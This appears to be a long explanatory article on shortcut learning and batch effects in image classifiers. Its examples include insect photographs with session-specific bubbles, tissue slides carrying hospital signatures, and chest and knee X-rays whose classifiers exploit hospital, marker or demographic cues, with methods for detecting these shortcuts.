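A more careful split of the original 5,400 photographs could not have revealed the problem, because each class had its own photography session. If both the training and test sets include photographs from a session, the classifier can identify the class in the test set from bubbles it saw in training. If the whole session is in the test set, the bubbles are new, but so is the insect, and even a classifier that was perfect at recognising insects could not have learned its name.

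Dietterich doesn't say whether each box took exactly one day. If the students needed several days for a box, and the bubbles changed each day, an engineer could train the classifier on images from some days and test it on images from others. The table shows the average score that a classifier relying only on bubbles would get under three arrangements.

| Order of photography | Random held-out test | Test on sessions left out of training |
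|---|---|---|
| One session for each class | 100% | No fair test: the classes are new too |
| Several sessions for each class, one class at a time | 100% | About 1.9% |
| All classes mixed in every session | About 1.9% | About 1.9% |

In the first arrangement, the engineer has to edit the old photographs or take new ones. Painting over the bubbles and running the classifier again would show how much it relied on them. A cleaner test is to take a few vials from every box, shuffle them and photograph them again. Five specimens from each class would give 270 photographs, enough to distinguish a score of 2% from one of 90%.

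### Why shuffling the vials works

A batch effect is a difference between groups of samples that comes from how they were handled, for example on different days, in different laboratories or by different technicians. The bubbles were a batch effect, and they became a shortcut because each batch contained only one class. If every batch had contained all the classes, the bubbles would have been only a nuisance.

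Dietterich's lesson was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". In the example above, the students could have shuffled a list of all 5,400 specimens and photographed 100 a day for 54 days, so that each class appeared about twice a day on average. By chance, one class might have appeared five or six times on a particular day, and a network could have memorised that. But the same pattern wouldn't carry over to the held-out photographs from that day, so the ordinary test would have exposed a classifier that relied on bubbles. Bubbles would also have been much less useful for telling the classes apart during training.

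The advice about unknown causes matters most. The project team photographed EPT54 with fixed lighting, focus and exposure, which dealt with the obvious differences between days, but apparently nobody had thought of bubbles. Shuffling would have broken the link between the class and the bubbles. It would also have broken any link with a fading lamp, cloudy alcohol or a new student who positioned the insects differently, without anyone having to think of these in advance.

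Shuffling the specimens would have been somewhat less convenient, because a student with a box of one species can label the whole session at once, whereas a shuffled session needs a reliable record for every vial. Lytle and colleagues already kept their stoneflies in individual vials with unique numbers, so at least that project had most of what it needed.

Photographing specimens in random order can't remove differences that arose before they reached the microscope. Lytle and colleagues note that sediment often discolours specimens. If nearly all the specimens of one species came from the same muddy river, they would be brown, and a classifier could learn to identify the species by the mud. To prevent this, collectors would have to find the species in several rivers, which isn't always possible. A saliency map might not reveal the problem either. Bubbles beside an insect are easy to notice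 on a map, but mud is on the insect itself, so the map would highlight the insect, just as it would for a classifier that was working properly.

### Boats instead of bubbles

In the fisheries competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, classifiers used the boat as a cue, and the validation pictures exposed the problem. Branwen remarks that ordinary tests on held-out data revealed the problem in most of the real examples in the collection, and questions whether those should count as cases of the tank story. The insect classifier is closer to the story because it did well, and nobody noticed the problem until they looked at what it was using.

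If several boats land the same kind of fish, it is also easier to separate boat from fish than to separate session from class in Dietterich's data. With ten boats, for example, an engineer could train the network on pictures from eight and test it on pictures from the other two. The network might still learn the first eight boats' usual catches, but that would help little on the other two. A random split would put pictures from all ten boats in both the training and test sets, so the network could score higher by associating each boat with its usual catch.

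Whether using the boat is a mistake depends partly on the purpose. If the same boats keep fishing the same waters, a boat's past catches help predict its next one. But if the program is supposed to notice when a boat lands something unusual, a network that relies on the boat will tend to be wrong in those cases.

The insect case partly supports Branwen's faith in ordinary checks, since a saliency map revealed the shortcut. But somebody had to make the map for a classifier that already seemed to work, and a good test score gives people little reason to look further.

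### Recent insect collections

Some newer collections include the information needed for a better test. *AquaMonitor* (Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues, 2025) presents 2.7 million images of 43,189 aquatic invertebrates from a Finnish lake-monitoring programme. The specimens arrived in containers sorted by taxon and sampling site, much like Dietterich's boxes, and the researchers photographed each one as it fell through a small tank of ethanol. They give the sampling site, sampling time and time of photography for each specimen.

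Their main test trains a classifier on the specimens from 2021 and tests it on those from 2022. Even if the staff photographed one container after another, memorising the bubbles from particular 2021 sessions would help a classifier little in 2022. Of the 109 classes in the 2022 data, 85 also occur in the 2021 data, so for most classes the classifier is tested on a familiar kind of insect photographed in a new session. Dietterich's photographs couldn't be used for such a test if each class had only one session.

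The split by year separates sites less well. The 2022 specimens came from 29 sites, 20 of which were also sampled in 2021. If the sediment at a site stains its insects, a classifier could still use the stains to help identify specimens from those 20 sites. Impiö and colleagues recorded the sites, so other researchers can score a classifier separately on specimens from the nine new ones.

AquaMonitor also includes a conventional test, which combines the two years and covers 42 of the more common classes. Its splits spread each taxon and each site evenly across the training and test data, so a site-specific cue learned in training also helps on the test data. Impiö and colleagues included this test partly to show that such splits are unsuitable for judging how well a classifier would do in real monitoring.

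They also report a batch effect in their own data. They photographed most specimens in 91% ethanol but used 96% for a subset that also has DNA sequences, and the specimens in that subset fell at a different speed. The subset covers only 23 classes, all from 2021. Falling speed is partly a legitimate clue, because heavier specimens fall faster, but here it also depends on the ethanol concentration. Anyone who trains a classifier on falling speed will need to allow for that.

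Other datasets include images taken outside the laboratory. Impiö and colleagues describe AMI, a 2024 moth collection that combines 2.5 million images from an online database with 14,105 identified specimens from camera traps. *Fine-Grained Taxonomy with Vision Models* (2025) tests 12 models on four datasets covering 1,769 species, mainly to improve the identification of ground beetles, and includes both laboratory and field photographs. A classifier that depends on a laboratory's bubbles should fail in the field. But the lighting, the background and the insect's posture change too, so a lower score in the field wouldn't show that the bubbles were the cause. To test that, researchers still need to photograph the same kinds of insect with the same equipment, in mixed order.

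## Tissue slides: models that recognise the hospital or a correlated trait

In Dietterich's insect collection, each photography session left its own pattern of bubbles. Hospitals also leave identifiable marks on tissue slides, because each one prepares and scans tissue in its own way. Each also treats a different mix of patients, so recognising the hospital can help a model predict the diagnosis or outcome. Researchers could stain and scan all the slides in one laboratory, but they can't shuffle patients between hospitals as the students could have shuffled vials.

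### From tissue to pixels

After a biopsy or an operation, a laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin. Technicians cut thin sections, place them on glass slides and stain them with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. The image can be more than 100,000 pixels on each side, too large for most networks to process whole, so a program cuts it into tiles. In the simplest training method, every tile gets the label of the patient it came from.

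Most of these steps leave traces of the laboratory in the image, as Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. Freezing and fixing distort tissue in different ways. Colours depend on the stain's recipe and the staining time, and scanners differ in calibration and resolution. A September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, adds image compression and section thickness to these sources of variation.

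### Predicting what nobody can see

Many cancer drugs work only on tumours with a particular mutation or protein. The tests for these are slow and expensive, and sometimes a biopsy doesn't leave enough tissue, according to *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*. Almost every cancer patient already has a stained slide, so a model that could predict the test result from the slide would be useful.

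There is good evidence that tissue slides contain some information about molecular biomarkers. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026) reviewed 110 studies and concluded that together they support this. But the signal is often weak. Researchers usually report its strength as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* (2024), the average AUC was 0.636 for small mutations in genes that drive cancer.

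A weak signal that people can't see is hard to check. When a model outlines a tumour, a pathologist can look at the same cells and disagree. When a saliency map highlighted a bubble, Dietterich's group could see that it was not an insect. But if a map highlights a patch of pink tissue as evidence of a mutation, nobody knows whether the patch really is evidence of it.

### Recognising the hospital

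Howard and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, studied The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that pairs more than 20,000 digital slides with genetic and clinical data. Many hospitals contributed tissue to TCGA, and many published models have been trained and tested only on its data. They took slides from more than 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer and trained a network to identify the hospital that had submitted each one.

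The model could pick out a hospital's slides from the rest with an average AUC ranging from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for a common kidney cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so differences in those facts can't account for much of the result.

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, in which a program adjusts every slide's colours towards a common standard. This made the hospitals only a little harder to recognise. Average AUCs stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method the researchers tried, including conversion to grey. Texture also differed between hospitals, and normalising the colours did little to change it.

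They also simulated a laboratory mark using slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. The network had to find 23 target patients among 69. When the researchers raised the hue, saturation and brightness of all the target slides by up to 5%, the network found them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The best normalisation method lowered the AUC only to 0.934. Adding a biological difference between the target patients and the rest had less influence than the colour change. This supports the view that the hospital networks were mostly using technical marks, but doesn't prove it, since the real hospitals differed in more ways than the simulated ones.

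### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

A model that can recognise hospitals doesn't necessarily use that ability to predict mutations. To test whether models do, Howard and colleagues trained them to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, using two versions of threefold cross-validation. In both, they divided the patients into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each group had served as the test group. The usual version ignores hospitals when dividing the patients, so most hospitals have patients in both the training and test groups. The other version, which the researchers call preserved-site cross-validation, keeps all of a hospital's patients in one group.

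Assigning hospitals at random could put most of the mutated tumours in one group, which would distort the scores. The researchers therefore had a program search for the assignment with the smallest error, defined as

*E* = Σ (*patients of this class in this group* − *one third of all patients of this class*)²

where the sum runs over every class and every group. Suppose that six hospitals contribute 90 patients with a mutation and 150 without:

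| Hospital | With mutation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 35 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 30 |
| E | 15 | 25 |
| F | 15 | 25 |

A perfectly balanced group has 30 patients with the mutation and 50 without. Pairing A with B, C with D and E with F achieves this, so *E* = 0. Pairing A with C and B with D gives one group with 45 patients with the mutation and 35 without, and another with 15 and 65. Each of those four counts is off by 15, so *E* = 4 × 15² = 900. In the real data, the balance was perfect for 32 of the 58 features. All seven serious imbalances were in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

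With the usual split, the models could predict 56 of the features better than chance. When whole hospitals were held out, 51 of those 56 scores fell, and 20 of the features were no longer detectable. These are some of the larger falls, along with one smaller one:

| Feature | Cancer | AUC, usual split | AUC, whole hospitals held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
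| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* fusion | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The average fall across all 58 features was 0.069. If a typical mutation model scores about 0.64, that would be about half of its advantage over guessing.

Many predictions were largely unaffected, including those of tumour grade (how abnormal the cells look), oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer, and several mutations, such as *TP53* in breast cancer and *BRAF* in colorectal cancer. The Chicago results are therefore a reason to doubt particular predictions, especially of ancestry and survival, but not molecular prediction in general.

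Some of the falls may also be partly chance. An AUC of 0.404 is worse than guessing, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the genetic changes were rare, which makes the scores unstable. The split can also remove a real biological link if that link is present at only one hospital. When a score falls, the drop doesn't show whether the model had been using the stain, the scanner or a difference between the hospitals' patients.

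The researchers looked more closely at their own hospital, the University of Chicago. It was the only contributor of breast cancer slides with a majority of patients of African ancestry, 17 out of 20. Models trained with the usual split wrongly labelled significantly more tiles from its other patients as African, as one would expect if the models had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. However, all those errors came from three patients, and the significance test counted tiles, which aren't independent when they come from the same person.

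The trade site HealthExec, in *AI biopsy dilemma*, gave a different example, in which models trained at hospitals with affluent patients would make overly optimistic predictions for patients from poorer communities. The study didn't test this, though it is plausible.

### Adding half a hospital

In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) tested whether models use visual traces of the hospital a slide came from. They trained networks on TCGA slides from two hospitals to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and tested them on slides from a third source, Asterand. Then they added Asterand's adenocarcinomas, but none of its squamous tumours, to the training data and tested again.

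More data from Asterand ought to help, or at least do little harm. A network that has learned to associate Asterand's mark with adenocarcinoma will instead start to mislabel Asterand's squamous tumours. This is what happened to three standard networks, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Squamous errors with no Asterand slides in training | Squamous errors after adding Asterand adenocarcinomas |
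|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 10% | 57% |
| ResNet | 26% | 61% |
| DenseNet | 20% | 58% |

Adding only the squamous tumours also raised the error rate on adenocarcinomas, but by less. For EfficientNet, it rose from 63% to 70%. The paper's worked example of this experiment shows a much larger rise, from 48 to 198 errors in 256 slides (19% to 77%), but it comes from a single run and isn't typical.

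Kheiri and colleagues also combine the changes into one number, the "Deceptive Signal", which is the change in the error rate for the missing class minus the change for the added class. For EfficientNet in the table, the squamous error rate rose by 0.47 and the adenocarcinoma error rate fell by 0.53, from 0.63 to 0.10, so the signal is 0.47 − (−0.53) = 1.00. The highest value in the paper, 1.15 for ResNet, seems to be a mistake, because the error rates printed beside it give 0.37.

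The extra errors may also have another cause. Adding only adenocarcinomas makes them the majority of the training data, which could tilt a network towards answering "adenocarcinoma" for slides from any hospital. The researchers tested only on slides from the hospital they were investigating. Testing on the other hospitals too could have shown how much of the rise was specific to Asterand. An increase from 10% to 57% seems too large for a modest imbalance to explain, but the exact figures probably overstate the hospital's effect.

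### Traits that go with the mutation

Even if every laboratory used the same stain and scanner, a model could take a shortcut. Mutations correlate with other properties of a tumour, some of which are easy to see. If most tumours with a certain mutation are high-grade, a model can do well at predicting the mutation by recognising high-grade tumours, without detecting any effect of the mutation.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 have high-grade tumours and 50 have low-grade ones. Forty of the high-grade tumours have the mutation the model is meant to predict, compared with ten of the low-grade ones. If the model recognises only grade, it will score a mutated tumour above an unmutated one in 64% of randomly chosen pairs and tie in 32%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.80. But among the high-grade tumours alone, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

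Testing on held-out hospitals won't reveal that a model relies on tumour grade if the mutation goes with high grade at all of them, so researchers have to test within each grade. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick did this with data from 8,221 patients who had breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They tested two established kinds of slide model, CLAM and SlideGraph. During peer review they added classifiers built on TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports.

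The researchers' replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) give figures for *TP53* mutations in endometrial cancer. They trained the models on TCGA and also ran an external test, meaning one on images from a different source, in this case a collection called CPTAC. These are the AUCs for two classifiers that used TITAN:

| Classifier | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade only |
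|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Within TCGA, restricting the test to high-grade tumours lowers the models' accuracy somewhat, but they keep most of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy falls more when the models are tested on CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues point out that *TP53* mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in high-grade tumours in CPTAC, so a model that relied on grade would make wrong predictions there. This probably explains part of the drop. But the slides also came from different laboratories, and these figures can't separate the effect of the change in biology from that of a change in staining or scanning.

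In their replies the researchers also cite a *TP53* model whose AUC on high-grade tumours was 0.70 in TCGA and 0.36 in CPTAC. They attribute the drop to grade as well. Grade alone can't explain a score below 0.5, since every tumour in the comparison is high-grade. The model must have been using something else whose correlation with *TP53* mutation was reversed in CPTAC, such as finer differences among high-grade tumours, or the score may be partly noise.

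A reviewer asked whether differences between populations could explain the lower AUC within a single tumour grade. Dawood and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis using only 717 White patients. The AUC for oestrogen-receptor status still fell, from 0.85 in the whole group to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours, so race doesn't explain the fall. In a separate analysis, they trained new *TP53* models within each grade of breast cancer, and the AUC fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Those models also had fewer patients to learn from, which would lower their scores even if grade had no effect.

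According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, published on 2 March 2026, AI systems scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while tumour grade alone scored around 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so on those tasks the models add about five percentage points to what the hospital could get from its existing records. This may be the most useful comparison in the study, and any developer could make it.

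The statement's headline is less helpful, because a model that relies on grade is responding to the tumour and not to a laboratory's stain. The same is true of microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that often accompanies *BRAF* mutations in colorectal cancer. Some mutations may also raise the grade, in which case part of the performance a model loses when tested within a single grade reflects a real effect of the mutation. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026) also has a provocative headline, but its text more accurately reports that performance often depended on related biomarkers, grade or the overall number of mutations.

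A model that relies on a correlated biological trait can still lead to the wrong treatment. Doctors use immunotherapy for tumours with microsatellite instability, and drugs that block the mutated protein for tumours with the common *BRAF* mutation. Because the two usually occur together, a model that can't tell them apart may have a high AUC but be wrong about patients who have only one. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models could help decide whom to test first, but shouldn't replace the molecular test.

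### Cells cut out with a laser

A group at Brown University led by Thomas Serre found a more direct way to check a model that predicts mutations. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how the researchers used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung cancer tissue, then tested each cluster for mutations in the gene *KRAS*. This let them check the model's predictions for individual parts of a slide. The model was often right about a whole slide but wrong about many of the clusters in it.

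For tumour detection, by contrast, the group found that its models used sound evidence. This fits the general pattern, since tumour cells look different from normal cells, while many mutations may not visibly change the tissue.

Brown's own account of the study differs from the research paper. The institute says the model used inflammation in place of the mutation, whereas the paper says it used the tumour's subtype. The institute also goes too far in writing that the team "debunked" published claims about mutation models. The group tested its own models on one lung cancer problem, and a failure there doesn't overturn results for other genes and cancers, including those that held up in the Chicago test.

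### Stray tissue

Sometimes some of one patient's tissue ends up on another patient's slide. A pathologist who examines 80 to 100 slides a day can expect to see two or three like this and knows to ignore the extra piece. Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’* reports a test in which researchers added stray tissue, such as bladder or blood, to slides for three models that examined placentas and one that looked for prostate cancer. All four gave the stray tissue too much weight and made more mistakes.

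These models divide a fixed amount of attention among the pieces of a slide, so any attention given to stray tissue leaves less for the patient's own. If a fragment of bladder gets 40% of the attention, the entire placenta gets the remaining 60%.

This is a failure on unfamiliar input, not a shortcut. The models had trained on clean slides, so they could not have learned to associate bladder tissue with a particular diagnosis. It would have been a shortcut if, for example, one careless laboratory had handled most of the diseased placentas and left stray tissue on them. Training on slides with random contamination should teach a model to ignore it. In the shortcut case, adding more slides from the careless laboratory would only strengthen the link between stray tissue and disease.

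### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers for each new task. Pretraining on so many slides would ideally teach the network to disregard the stain.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly represented the hospital a slide came from. The numbers they produced predicted a slide's hospital better than its tissue or type of cancer. The study also found that when a classifier got the type of cancer wrong, it was usually because the model had represented the image as similar to images of other cancers from the same hospital. The developers of the ten models don't seem to have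 published replies.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites PathoROB, a benchmark in which 20 foundation models remained sensitive to non-biological differences across 34 medical centres. It also cites a study that digitised identical slides on different scanners. The models' predicted probabilities changed, though their AUC often barely did, and larger models weren't reliably more robust.

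A stable AUC can hide a problem like this because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the patients. If two patients score 0.45 and 0.55 with one scanner, and 0.55 and 0.65 with another, their order is the same and so is the AUC. But if the hospital treats any score above 0.5 as positive, the first patient's result depends on which scanner the hospital uses.

The November 2026 paper proposes a remedy called SPECTRA. It adds a small set of weights to the foundation model and trains them on tiles that show the same spot of tissue under several stains and scanners, so that the model gives matching tiles similar numbers. The method needs no diagnostic labels, and according to the paper it makes the models more robust and better at later tasks. It can't stop a model from relying on tumour grade or microsatellite instability, though, because those are the same in every scan of the same tissue.

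## X-rays: pneumonia, COVID-19 and the knees of beer drinkers

X-rays, like tissue slides, carry marks of the hospital that made them, and hospitals can vary widely in how many of their patients have a given disease. A hospital that X-rays mostly bedridden inpatients will find far more pneumonia than a clinic that X-rays people who walked in.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

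Differences between the patients explain part of that gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling also explains part of it. At Mount Sinai, a program labelled the images from the radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

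The researchers trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split and reserved Indiana for an external test. These are the AUCs:

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
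| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other, as one might expect. More surprisingly, the network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored an excellent 0.931 on their pooled X-rays, much higher than on either hospital's X-rays alone. At each hospital, it did about as well as a network trained only there.

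### How the hospital raises the pooled score

An AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai collection, 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 110,767 of the 138,648 without it came from NIH. So if you pick one image of each kind at random, the one with pneumonia will usually be from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH.

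One rule could rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignore everything else. A second rule could rank the hospitals the same way, but also compare two images from the same hospital as well as the jointly trained network could (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH).

| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Share of pairs | Hospital only | Hospital, then the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
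| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Always right | Always right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie | Right 80.5% of the time |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie | Right 73.3% of the time |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| **AUC** | | | **0.857** | **0.929** |

Zech and colleagues ran the hospital-only rule on their test images, where the mix was slightly different, and got 0.861. The second rule's 0.929 almost matches the network's 0.931. That doesn't prove the network worked this way, but recognising the hospital and having a fairly ordinary ability to spot pneumonia are enough to produce such a high score.

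It also changes how to read the drop to 0.815 in Indiana. The jointly trained network did better there than either of the others, and better than it did within Mount Sinai or NIH. Nothing much seems to have gone wrong in Indiana. The 0.931 was inflated. (Only 39 of the Indiana images had pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

The researchers then changed the link between hospital and disease on purpose. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with pneumonia in 5% of the whole group but with the cases divided differently between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group:

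| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the best evidence in the study. When the disease was equally common at the pooled hospitals, the pooled and Indiana scores agreed. As the difference in prevalence grew, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell, whichever hospital had the extra cases. Each Indiana figure is uncertain because it depends on those 39 cases, but the growing gap between the two columns is hard to explain any other way.

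### Naming the hospital

A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray did so correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The researchers found one obvious cue once they looked. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens.

Cropping out the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, the network could identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them. They suggest that differences in scanning, processing or file compression leave traces throughout the image.

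Restricting a model to one hospital doesn't necessarily help either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored in the archive with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

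Some shortcuts would pass even a test on X-rays from other hospitals. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung, by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the air, and would succeed at every hospital that treats the condition this way. But it would fail for patients who still need the diagnosis, such as those who have just arrived in the emergency department, because they have no tube yet.

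### COVID-19: sick patients from one collection, everyone else from another

In early 2020, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 had many old chest X-rays but very few new ones. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes how several groups took their positive images from sources such as GitHub-COVID, a repository of X-rays copied from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images from an existing hospital collection.

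The NIH collection was a popular source of negatives because its images date from 1992 to 2015, so none of the patients could have had COVID-19. But when the positives are figures from journals, any difference between the two sources matches the label perfectly. Dietterich's students had created the same problem by photographing one class of insect at a time.

DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 NIH images and 408 from GitHub-COVID. They also assembled a second dataset that looked fairer, from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report that the AUC of networks trained on one dataset fell from 0.992 on held-out images to 0.76 on the other dataset, while the AUC of those trained on the other fell from 0.995 to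 0.70. The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more.

The researchers tested two explanations for the drop other than shortcut learning. One was the size of the network, which had millions of adjustable numbers, but simpler models had the same gap. The other was that the Valencia patients might have been harder to classify, because many had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. Counting only patients whose radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 didn't close the gap.

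Judging by the dataset statistics, one likely shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam can pass through the chest from back to front, the standard view, or from front to back, which is common with portable machines. In Valencia, 58.1% of the positive images were front-to-back views, compared with 4.7% of the negative ones. A rule based only on beam direction would have an AUC of about 0.77 there. In the other dataset, front-to-back views made up 26% of the GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the NIH images, so the same rule would do slightly worse than guessing.

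### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps to see what their networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

The researchers then trained a pair of generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The redrawn "positive" images had cloudier lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but often had different markers and borders too. These changes show which differences between the collections a network could learn. When the researchers gave the redrawn images to their classifiers, the answers switched, so the classifiers were evidently relying on at least some of these differences.

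The most direct test was to edit the X-rays by hand. In the published example, the researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image. The network's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. Its estimate for the positive image fell only from near certainty to just under 99%. As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect.

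The researchers also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images. The network's estimated chance that the image was positive rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. That's a huge increase for a medically irrelevant change, though the network would still have called the patient negative. These single examples establish that the cues affected the network's answer, but not how many diagnoses depended on the cues.

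DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and some of the rest may have come from cues that work on both. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly on either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, sex would have been a useful cue that an external test could not expose. The researchers didn't measure how much such cues contributed, so their conclusion is an inference, though a reasonable one.

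The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The team trained its own networks to imitate models that others had recently proposed, using the same kinds of data and often the same design, although the announcement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) said the team had examined those models. The originals very likely have the same problem, but the team did not test them by swapping the markers.

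The later paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts in the image collections themselves. It used "detectives", networks built to respond to one particular cue, to check whether that cue alone could separate positive from negative images. Sharpness or contrast alone could do so in COVIDx, a widely used collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts based on markers, shoulders or the direction of the beam.

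### Beans, beer and knees

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in late 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

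The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knees that also included questions about participants' diets. Earlier the same year, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had shown that a small standard network could identify the clinical centre where one of these X-rays was taken with more than 95% accuracy. The patients also differed considerably between centres. If people near one centre eat more refried beans than people near another, a network that recognises the centre can predict bean consumption better than chance without using any information about the knee.

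The networks may have used other shortcuts besides the centre. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* also mentions differences in X-ray equipment, and Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* adds race and gender. The popular site ZME Science reports that networks could predict sex with 98.7% accuracy, the centre with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. Sex is visible in the size and shape of the knee bones. If more men than women in the study drank beer, some of the 0.73 may have come from anatomical differences between the sexes rather than from anything specific to beer drinkers.

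When the researchers tried to remove the influence of the manufacturer or the site, the networks found other patterns to use. Dartmouth Health calls these attempts "only marginally successful". Hill said that a network prevented from learning one such element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". Networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. These results are discouraging for anyone who plans to fix a medical dataset by correcting for the one confounder they have thought of.

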